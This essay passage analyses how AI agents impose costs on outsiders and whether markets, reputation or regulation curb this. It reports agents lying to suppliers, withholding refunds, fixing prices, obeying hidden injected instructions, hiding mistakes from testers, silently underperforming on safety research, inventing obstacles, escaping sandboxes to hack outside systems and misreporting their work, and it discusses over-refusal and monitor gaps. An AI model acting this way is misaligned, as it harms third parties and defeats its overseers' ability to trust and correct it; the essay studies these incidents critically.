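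Buyers can protect themselves by paying a mechanic $150 for an inspection. This is worthwhile when every agent hides defects, because the inspection has a one-in-five chance of saving the buyer $1,600, or $320 on average. If every buyer pays for an inspection, agents gain nothing by lying, but buyers have to keep paying because lying would become profitable again if they stopped.

Refusing to deal with untrusted agents changes the result more. Suppose buyers can recognize an agent that always discloses faults, and will pay $8,000 only when such an agent describes the car as sound. Owners of sound cars switch to that agent to get the extra $400. A growing share of the cars left with other agents are faulty, so the price of those cars falls toward $6,000, at which point hiding a fault gains nothing. The constraint protects outsiders, but it also earns more money for the four in five users who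 own sound cars, so a company can sell an agent that has it.

This only works if purchasers know which agent they are dealing with and what it will do. The user can also easily get around it by not telling the agent about the gearbox. The agent can then honestly say that it knows of no fault, so a careful purchaser may still want the mechanic.

### What agents have done in experiments

Most people would be reluctant to tell an agent to lie, but they may be able to get it to lie by giving it a goal instead. In a 2025 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16% were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal between accuracy and profit. This suggests that demand for agents that deceive may extend well beyond habitual liars.

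In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on business tasks, published results from a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. An agent starts with $500, runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and is told to do whatever it takes to maximize its final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and deliberately didn't send it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Kolt had warned that agents acting for competing vendors might learn to collude in this way.

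No real person lost money, the instructions invited ruthlessness, and the model seems to have recognized that it was in a simulation. It is also unclear how much of the profit came from dishonesty. But the test ranks agents by money alone, so a business that used the ranking to choose an agent might unintentionally select for deception.

Real customers have found an agent easier to exploit than the simulation suggests. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. As Desai and Riedl mention, it also turned down an offer that would have earned a 567% markup. Here the shop's owner needed protection and would have wanted a tougher agent.

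Anthropic then ran an experiment called Project Deal, in which Claude agents bargained with each other to buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. The stronger model got better deals, but the people with the weaker one didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. The participants were colleagues trading small items, so they had little reason to deceive each other. Still, the result suggests that people who do badly against someone else's agent may not realize it, in which case they won't complain or refuse to deal with that agent again.

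Microsoft researchers studied how businesses might deceive customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that they released in November 2025. Agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants. Some businesses used false credentials, false claims of popularity or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, while GPT-4o and some smaller open models fell for the hidden instructions and sent all their payments to the manipulative business. Most agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a quick reply gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did.

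These models are all old now, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but the difference between them still shows that permission to deceive is worth much less when the counterparty has a good agent. Resistance to manipulation protects the agent's buyer, so competition can reduce the profit from deceiving others without anyone having to pay for honesty. The benefit goes to people who have such agents, though, and a private purchaser who bargains for himself may become a more attractive target.

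### Amazon and Perplexity

Large websites can refuse agents more effectively than individuals can. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose web browser Comet includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon said Perplexity had ignored requests to stop, disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, and quickly got around a technical block. Perplexity replied that the agent acts with the user's permission and should have the same access as the user.

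In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. The dispute is about what a principal can authorize. If Amazon's argument prevails, a user can't authorize an agent to enter a site whose owner has excluded it, even to use her own account.

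Amazon has a commercial interest in which shopping agents can use its site. It has its own agent, Rufus, which it said in 2025 was on course to add $10 billion to its annual sales, and it earns money by showing advertisements to human shoppers. A loyal agent that ignored advertisements and compared prices elsewhere would help users but hurt Amazon's business. A site that can block dishonest agents can also block loyal ones, and customers may not be able to tell which it is doing.

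### What counterparties can demand

A site can restrict agents without banning them. Desai and Riedl note that many online services already require outside software to present a key, which they issue only to customers with verified accounts. If an agent misbehaves, the service can limit its requests or cancel the key. These checks can stop a flood of fake orders, but they do less to prevent lies in a negotiation, because an authenticated agent can still describe a faulty car as sound.

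Identifying agents would also let smaller businesses choose which ones to deal with. According to Desai and Riedl, agency law doesn't require anyone to disclose that an AI agent is acting, but it encourages disclosure about principals. A human agent who doesn't reveal that he is acting for someone else becomes a party to the contract and must perform it. That threat has little effect on software with no money of its own. Desai and Riedl favour disclosure anyway, because a restaurant that dislikes how an agent behaves could then refuse its bookings.

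Requiring agents to disclose that they are AIs is itself a third-party-protecting constraint, though. If restaurants turn away agents that identify themselves, users will prefer an agent that passes for a person. An industry rule or a law could remove that advantage by requiring every agent to disclose, but only if sites can detect the ones that don't. Sites could also give users a reason to want disclosure by offering identified agents faster service or better access.

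Agents could make reputation more useful than it is among private sellers. Someone who sells a car every eight years has little reputation to lose, but an agent that sells 10,000 cars a year leaves a record that buyers could pool and compare. The record would have to separate an agent's conduct from its users', since even an honest agent will sometimes repeat a user's lie.

As O'Keefe and colleagues note, contract law already lets a purchaser undo a contract they agreed to because of the seller's fraudulent or material misrepresentation, if they were justified in relying on it. The principal also can't easily blame the software. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline didn't want to give, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

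Undoing the sale isn't enough to deter lying. Suppose 30% of buyers discover the faulty gearbox, prove that the agent lied, and return the car for a refund. The seller gets back a $6,000 car and is no worse off than if she had been honest. In the other 70% of cases she keeps the extra $2,000, so lying still gains her $1,400 on average. To make lying unprofitable, she would have to pay an additional penalty of about $4,700 each time she was caught. Few buyers would go to court over $2,000, so the real chance of a refund may be well below 30%. But an agent's messages leave a written record, which makes a lie easier to prove than a spoken one.

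All these checks depend on someone who took part in the deal. If two vendors' agents agree to raise prices, each is the other's counterparty and neither has a reason to object. The customers who pay more were not in the conversation and may never learn about it.

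## Catastrophic misalignment as a cost borne by non-buyers

Two AI agents that fix prices harm the shoppers who pay those prices. A badly misaligned AI system could harm everyone alive, and each of its buyers would bear only a tiny part of the loss.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its developer and user did not intend. Usually the damage is small, as when a coding agent reports that a program works without having run it. Misalignment would be catastrophic if a much more capable system resisted correction and killed or disempowered most of humanity. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

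Some customers want to misuse an AI system, such as a thief who wants a chatbot to help him steal, but no customer wants a misaligned system that ignores its instructions. Buyers might therefore pay for alignment to protect themselves, which would also protect everyone else.

### The arithmetic of a shared risk

Suppose each purchase of an AI system adds a 1-in-10¹² (one in a trillion) chance that everyone dies. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A buyer who values her own life at $10 million then bears an expected cost of

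$10,000,000 / 10¹² = $0.00001

or a thousandth of a cent. If all 8 billion people value their lives as highly, the same purchase costs them $80,000 together.

Suppose a safeguard would remove this risk and add $3 to the price. The table shows what the safeguard is worth, depending on whose lives are counted.

| Whose lives count | Number of people | Value of the safeguard per purchase |
|---|---|---|
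| The buyer's | 1 | $0.00001 |
| The seller's staff and their families | 20,000 | $0.20 |
| Americans | 340 million | $3,400 |
| Everyone | 8 billion | $80,000 |

People in poor countries can't pay $10 million for their own safety, but valuing each life at only $100,000 would still give a total of $800. In the earlier market-share model, a product with this safeguard loses share as fast as the one with the misuse filter.

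Even a buyer who gave each stranger's life only one 25,000th of the weight she gives her own would value the safeguard at $3.20, which is more than its $3 price. Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Smith added that the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save his finger. Perhaps most buyers would pay the $3 if they saw the choice that way, but they see a higher price and a risk that is too small to imagine and that experts dispute.

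The seller decides for all its customers at once. Over a billion purchases, the chance of catastrophe reaches about 1 in 1,000 and the safeguard costs $3 billion. Removing that risk to their own lives would be worth only $200 million to the staff and their families, so they would pay for the safeguard out of self-interest only if the total risk were above 1.5%. At 1% they would rather save the money, although humanity's expected loss would be $800 trillion. An employee with qualms can't change much by resigning, because the company will hire someone nearly as good.

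A common objection is that AI developers would die in a catastrophe too, so they have no reason to race toward one if they understand the danger. This objection has some force for large risks that developers acknowledge. Those who make it often say that the real problem is ignorance, since nobody can predict what widely used AI will do over decades. But ignorance and externalities call for different remedies. Research can reduce ignorance, but a developer who knew that the risk was exactly 1% would still have too little reason to pay for safeguards.

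Catastrophic misalignment is harder to handle than other externalities, such as a bakery's noise, which neighbours can bargain over with the baker, or its smoke, which a city can regulate. A risk to the whole world may need agreement between countries, which is hard to reach when the harm might come long after the profits and many people doubt it will come at all. The table suggests that one large country would gain from requiring the safeguard even if it counted only the benefits to its own citizens. But its government may fear that foreign companies would take the business and create the risk anyway. The threat of lawsuits does little to deter companies, since none could pay damages on this scale.

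### The case that buyers will pay for alignment

The figure of a thousandth of a cent excludes any harm a misaligned system does short of catastrophe. A firm whose coding agent deletes the wrong database loses money that week and may change vendors. If the training that prevents this also prevents a more capable system from seizing power, buyers who care only about their databases will pay for both. Alignment would then spread even if nobody considered catastrophe, as resistance to hijacking does in the earlier model.

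*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that some alignment techniques make models more useful as well as safer. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that human judges prefer. The technique made models less toxic and much more useful, so every leading laboratory adopted it, probably for commercial reasons. The post quotes a 2022 finding by Anthropic that such training improved large models, although models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. It also cites evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, instead of just the final answer, improves both performance and safety. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025) likewise argues that alignment research can give companies a competitive edge.

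A more general version of the argument applies to any unsafe technology. People fly only if the benefits outweigh the danger, so flying leaves them better off on average, even though some of them die. An unsafe technology therefore makes the world much worse only if its accidents mostly hit people who don't use it, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory. Even then, people have less reason to use a technology the more unsafe it is, and everyone has some reason to help fix it. An AI system that might turn on its owner seems more like an aeroplane than a virus in this respect.

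Competition can weaken this deterrent. During the Cold War, American policymakers kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, knowingly risking accidents for military strength. One crashed in Greenland in 1968. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had declared itself free of nuclear weapons but couldn't enforce this against the United States. The Americans later came to rely on missiles and submarines, which were safer. They had time to change because none of the crashes set off a nuclear explosion.

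Readers of the 2024 post raised two other objections. One, similar to Leike's caveat about InstructGPT, was that refusals may carry a positive tax even if the technique as a whole does not. The other was that alignment research can make AI more useful on average while the easiest way to build an extremely powerful system remains a dangerous one. The post's reply accepted the second point. The post's argument requires a technique that prevents catastrophe and improves performance so much that no competitor can do without it, and nobody has yet found one.

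### Frequent faults and hidden faults

Customers can get a fault fixed by buying a different product if they notice the fault, blame the right product and survive. Many forms of misalignment meet these conditions. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tested it on real coding tasks from its own employees. In about 1 task in 400, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At that rate, a firm that runs 1,200 such tasks has a 95% chance of at least one such incident, so the developer has a strong commercial reason to make them rarer.

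Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, produced about half as many serious warnings in a similar simulation but completed simulated attacks on outside targets more often. One would expect this if developers mainly fix the faults users experience. However, the increase in completed attacks may partly reflect greater hacking skill, and the two tests measured different things.

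The same firm would have only about a 1-in-800,000 chance of encountering a one-in-a-billion fault in 1,200 tasks, and if that one failure is a global catastrophe, it would be too late for anyone to switch vendors. Delayed failures pose the same problem, because a system that behaves well until it controls enough computers to resist correction would have excellent reviews until then.

Hidden faults can help sales. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a model that pretends to be aligned with a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks. To clients, he looks as law-abiding as an honest trader and more effective, so they would prefer him. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained the model o3 to reason about rules against deception. In their tests, o3 then withheld or distorted relevant information in 0.4% of cases,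 down from 13%. But rare, serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

Such concealment has also appeared outside deliberate tests for it. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, repeatedly wrote instructions for later versions of itself on how to hide mistakes from testers. OpenAI found and disclosed this itself. To a customer, the model would only have seemed to make fewer mistakes.

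Complaints do reveal some hidden faults. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that in late August 2026 users began complaining that GPT-6 Astra was doing worse work on AI safety research, inventing obstacles and dropping workable approaches without telling them. In OpenAI's subsequent tests, the model met 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety research tasks, compared with 16% in ordinary ones. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage and suspected that its own safety training had accidentally rewarded silent evasion. These users were experts who knew what good work looked like, and they encountered the fault repeatedly. Users would have neither that expertise nor repeated exposure if a fault appeared only once, in a situation nobody had seen before.

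### Agents that broke into other people's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models, apparently looking for answers to the test. They reached a limited set of data and several accounts, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. For months, the agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

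Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists break-ins that affected other outsiders, namely Australia's public health insurance system, a service that distributes Ruby programs and a German coding forum. It also says the agents targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Anthropic also reported that test versions of its models had entered outside systems.

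These organizations were harmed as third parties, even if they were also OpenAI customers. Many of the agents were in training or testing, so no customer could have prevented the damage by choosing a different product. The victims had to investigate and repair their systems, and there seems to be no public estimate of their total costs. The agents also harmed users. OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing sites.

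OpenAI then stopped some of its own work three times.

| What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August |
| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A research agent got onto the internet on 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October |
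| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model exceeded its authorization and misreported its work | Permanent, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the first pause ended. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to research. The expanded monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

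The new monitoring didn't work quite as planned. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause any activity that set off the most serious kind of alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that when the research agent reached a public chatbot in September, the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. That alert may not have been in the most serious category, but two and a half hours is a long time to let a system that can hack keep running.

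### Why OpenAI paused

Conscience, commercial self-interest and fear of regulation could each explain the pauses, and the evidence doesn't separate them cleanly.

Self-interest best explains why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it described its work to the user. Customers would dislike both faults, which supports the claim that a disobedient AI system is a bad product.

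However, Jain also said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized actions. Buyers like an agent that keeps trying, but such an agent may break into someone else's computer when it is blocked. If the same trait attracts customers and endangers outsiders, the alignment tax on limiting it is unlikely to be negative.

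OpenAI quickly replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the new model arrived days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the safety document quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of misleading reports. It may have judged the remaining problem milder, or been less willing to wait a second time.

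OpenAI's August pause looks more like restraint. No law seems to have required it, and it risked letting OpenAI's closest rival gain ground. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. But the pause may also have served OpenAI's own interests. Its agents had just attacked another company, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a second break-in could have hurt it far more than losing two weeks of training. Agents that can escape their test environment also endanger the developer's own systems.

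Regulators were a growing threat by then. In August the European Union gained powers to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to coverage republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a Democrat, was promoting a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models. Florida's attorney general later asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. A company that pauses voluntarily can argue that it doesn't need such rules.

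GPT-6.2 is the strongest sign that OpenAI would accept some cost to protect outsiders. The company tightened the limits on security work and admitted that they blocked some legitimate research, which made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026). It also cut the price of Astra by 20% for developers and improved its performance on other work, so most customers still got a better deal than before, as they did with Fable 5.1. It is hard to know what OpenAI would do without such improvements to offer.

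The pauses were short, whatever the motive. OpenAI says it used the second one to find and repair weaknesses, including previously unknown flaws in software that many other companies use, so 11 days may have been enough. But outsiders couldn't confirm this. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

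### An experiment on falling behind

If fear of rivals keeps pauses short, we would expect people who are losing a race to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this in an online game with 338 participants. Each participant played a company racing one other player to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the leader at the end won 100 units.

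Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback, which could wipe out everything a winner had earned in the game. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen unsafe development in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing all their earnings.

Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. Among players who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one.

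The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared and may have reversed.

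The game also can't show that competition causes recklessness, because there was no comparison group without a rival. It involved two strangers, a few minutes of play and small stakes, whereas AI companies have regulators, reputations and many competitors. Most importantly here, the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while most of the harm from a catastrophe caused by a real AI developer would fall on other people. Players might take more risks if strangers were the ones harmed, or they might be more careful out of conscience, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

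If developers do copy their rivals' risk-taking, they might also copy their restraint, provided they can see it. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest monitoring, transparency and credible commitments to safe development. In the earlier example, no company would lose market share by adding the $3 safeguard if they all added it at the same time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked Congress for guidance on whether an industry-wide slowdown would violate antitrust law. Such agreements draw antitrust scrutiny for good reason, since companies could also use them to keep out new competitors and raise prices.

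## Reputation as a reason to protect outsiders

A company can have a commercial reason to protect outsiders even if its customers don't care about them, because it also depends on others who might. Advertisers try to keep their brands away from offensive material, a concern they call brand safety. A bank may not want to buy a chatbot that is notorious for degrading women. App stores and payment firms can cut off a product, employees can resign, and investors can refuse to invest more.

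Such pressure can quickly lead a company to protect people who have never been its customers. In December 2020 a newspaper column described videos of rape and child abuse on the pornography site Pornhub. Within a week Visa and Mastercard had stopped handling payments there, and a few days later the site took down most of its videos, including all those from unverified users.

### When reputation protects outsiders

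Reputation gives a seller reason to protect outsiders only if four conditions hold. People must be able to see the harm and trace it to the product. The harm must offend someone with commercial power over the seller, and losing their business must cost the seller more than preventing the harm would.

Suppose a misuse filter costs a company $3 million a quarter. Without the filter, there is a 25% chance of a serious incident each quarter. Journalists notice 80% of such incidents and trace 90% of those to the product, and half of the traced ones lead partners to withdraw business worth $40 million. (These figures are invented.) The company's expected loss without the filter is

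0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × $40 million = $3.6 million

so it keeps the filter. Because the chances multiply, one low figure is enough to reverse the result. If journalists could trace only 10% of incidents, as might happen with scam emails, the expected loss would be $400,000 and the company would save money by dropping the filter.

The harm to the victims affects this calculation only if it changes what partners notice or how they react, so the internalized share can be high for a small scandal and close to zero for a large harm that nobody traces.

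### Sexualized images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In August 2025, xAI gave it a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot. Late that December, X users began asking Grok's account to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. The account posted the results publicly.

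Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that requests surged after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Over the next nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

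Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The CCDH classified 65% of the sample as sexualized, which implies about 3 million such images overall. It also found 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives the estimate for children a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

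A third group, the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from the last week of December. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. These definitions include ordinary swimwear, and none of the methods could establish whether the person in a picture had consented. Even if only a tenth of the images in the lower estimate showed unwilling people, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

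### What happened to usage

The scandal doesn't seem to have driven users away. On 6 January, X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. According to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026), downloads of the separate Grok app passed 20 million in January, and it became one of the ten most downloaded apps in Apple's App Store for the first time.

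Then X restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users. Social Media Today's *Grok downloads fall nearly 60%* reports that downloads had fallen by almost 60%, to 8.3 million, by April. The argument implies such a fall if the harmful feature attracted customers. But the fall may also have other causes, because the paywall covered harmless images too and app downloads often fall after a burst of publicity.

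Other figures suggest the scandal mattered less to Grok's growth. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Grok's share of daily American chatbot-app users rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026, though most of that year came before the scandal. *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that monthly users of Grok's features rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million at the end of March, after the restrictions. So the restrictions may have kept new customers away from xAI without shrinking its existing business.

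### What partners and regulators did

Investors showed little alarm. On 6 January xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, although investors had probably committed the money before the scandal. Companies were slow to adopt Grok, but that may reflect its quality as much as its reputation.

Apple put more pressure on xAI, though in private. Three US senators had publicly asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. In a letter to the senators that NBC News obtained in April, Apple said it had found X's app largely fixed but had rejected an update to the Grok app and warned that it might remove Grok from the store. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved a second submission. Grok stayed in the store throughout, and MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026)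 notes that people could easily get around some of the changes.

Governments responded early and publicly. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States were among the countries that began investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, then opened a formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

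| Date in 2026 | Pressure at about that time | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Public outcry and the first government investigations | Only paying users can make images on X |
| 14 January | More investigations, and blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | X bars images of real people in revealing clothing |
| January onward | Apple's threat to remove the app | xAI changes the Grok app until Apple accepts it |
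| By 14 October | An investigation by Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | xAI stops British users from making or viewing pornography in the Grok app |

X's first restriction greatly reduced the number of images but, as Futurism noted, still let paying users digitally undress people. A company that thought the feature indefensible would have removed it for everyone. The second restriction was much stricter but did not cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters tested Grok after these changes and found that it still produced sexualized images of people even when told they did not consent.

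Legal and political pressure probably did more than commercial pressure to change X. When X restricted the feature, it was bringing in traffic, no partner is known to have left, and several governments were threatening fines or blocks. Commercial pressure from Apple is a more plausible cause of the changes to the Grok app, because xAI needed Apple's approval for an update, though Apple was responding partly to politicians. The causes overlap too much for the dates to show which mattered most, and X's managers may also have been ashamed.

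The regulators had this influence before they reached any conclusions. In October Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. The European investigation was still open in December, when Vergnolle (2026), a legal scholar, called it a test of whether Europe could enforce its rules at all. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* notes that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". If the investigations end without penalties, the next company may be less afraid of being investigated.

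### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies may not sell systems designed for this purpose or, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), systems that lack reasonable safety measures against it. The ban can therefore apply to a general chatbot like Grok as well as a specialized app. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

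Reputation does little to restrain the specialized apps, because their only function is to create fake nude images of people and their makers have no respectable brand to protect. Euronews (2026) puts total downloads of deepfake pornography apps at more than 705 million. Authorities can enforce a ban on these apps if they can find the sellers.

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. These companies have reputations to protect, and app stores are easier to find than anonymous developers and have more to lose.

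The main doubt is about enforcement. Before the ban took effect, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully worked out how national authorities and its AI Office would divide the work. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed a new law or just the will to enforce the old one. Enforcement is also politically difficult, since the White House called an earlier fine on X an attack on free speech.

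### Advertiser boycotts

Social networks have faced this kind of commercial pressure for longer than AI companies have. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies, including Unilever and Verizon, stopped advertising on Facebook in protest at hateful posts. Facebook's advertising revenue grew 10% year over year in the second quarter and 22% in the third, which included the boycott. The pandemic was pushing businesses to advertise online, so revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was small and most of the companies soon came back. The boycotters were a tiny fraction of Facebook's about nine million advertisers.

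The boycott may have affected Facebook's rules for longer than it affected its revenue. In late June, as large advertisers were joining, Mark Zuckerberg announced a ban on more kinds of hateful claims in advertisements and labels for some rule-breaking posts by politicians. In October the company banned Holocaust denial. Civil rights groups and its own employees were demanding changes at the same time, so the new rules can't be attributed to the advertisers alone. In January 2025 the company, by then called Meta, loosened its rules on hateful speech.

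Advertisers hurt X much more. Musk said in 2023 that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half since he bought it in 2022. He didn't restore the old rules, and he publicly swore at advertisers who left. A rich owner can tolerate losses that would worry ordinary shareholders. The boycott may also have left X with advertisers who are harder to offend, weakening advertiser pressure by the time of the Grok scandal.

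### Embarrassment and harm

Business partners react to what embarrasses them, which may not be what does the most harm. In February 2024 people mocked Google's Gemini chatbot for drawing Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. Google stopped it from making any images of people and took about six months to bring the feature back, and then only for some customers. The pictures had insulted many people but injured hardly anyone, and the ban stopped teachers and illustrators from making harmless pictures of people. Reputation can therefore encourage over-refusal, because a single offensive answer brings a company worse press than many needless refusals.

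Payment companies can have the same effect. In July 2025 the game store itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment companies objected to some of them. This affected lawful games as well as abusive ones, and the developers who lost sales had little influence over the payment companies.

Reputation may give companies little reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly across many people. For example, ten thousand AI-written comments might slightly distort a town's debate about a new road without giving any advertiser a reason to leave.

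A company can also reduce the visibility of harm instead of the harm itself. X first restricted Grok's public account and left the private app unrestricted. Musk had sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech, though a judge dismissed the case and an appeal was pending in January 2026. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh reports that AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, says X blocked its research on these images. The law can help protect outside research. The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for restricting researchers' access to data, and the following July it accepted measures X had proposed to remedy violations behind the fine, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports.

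### The price of disclosing misuse

If visible harm damages a company's reputation, a company that reports misuse of its own product may suffer more than one that keeps quiet. *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, claims that the market "has historically punished such disclosures" with lower valuations, regulatory scrutiny and damaged reputations. It offers no data, but the disclosure that prompted the paper can be used to test the claim.

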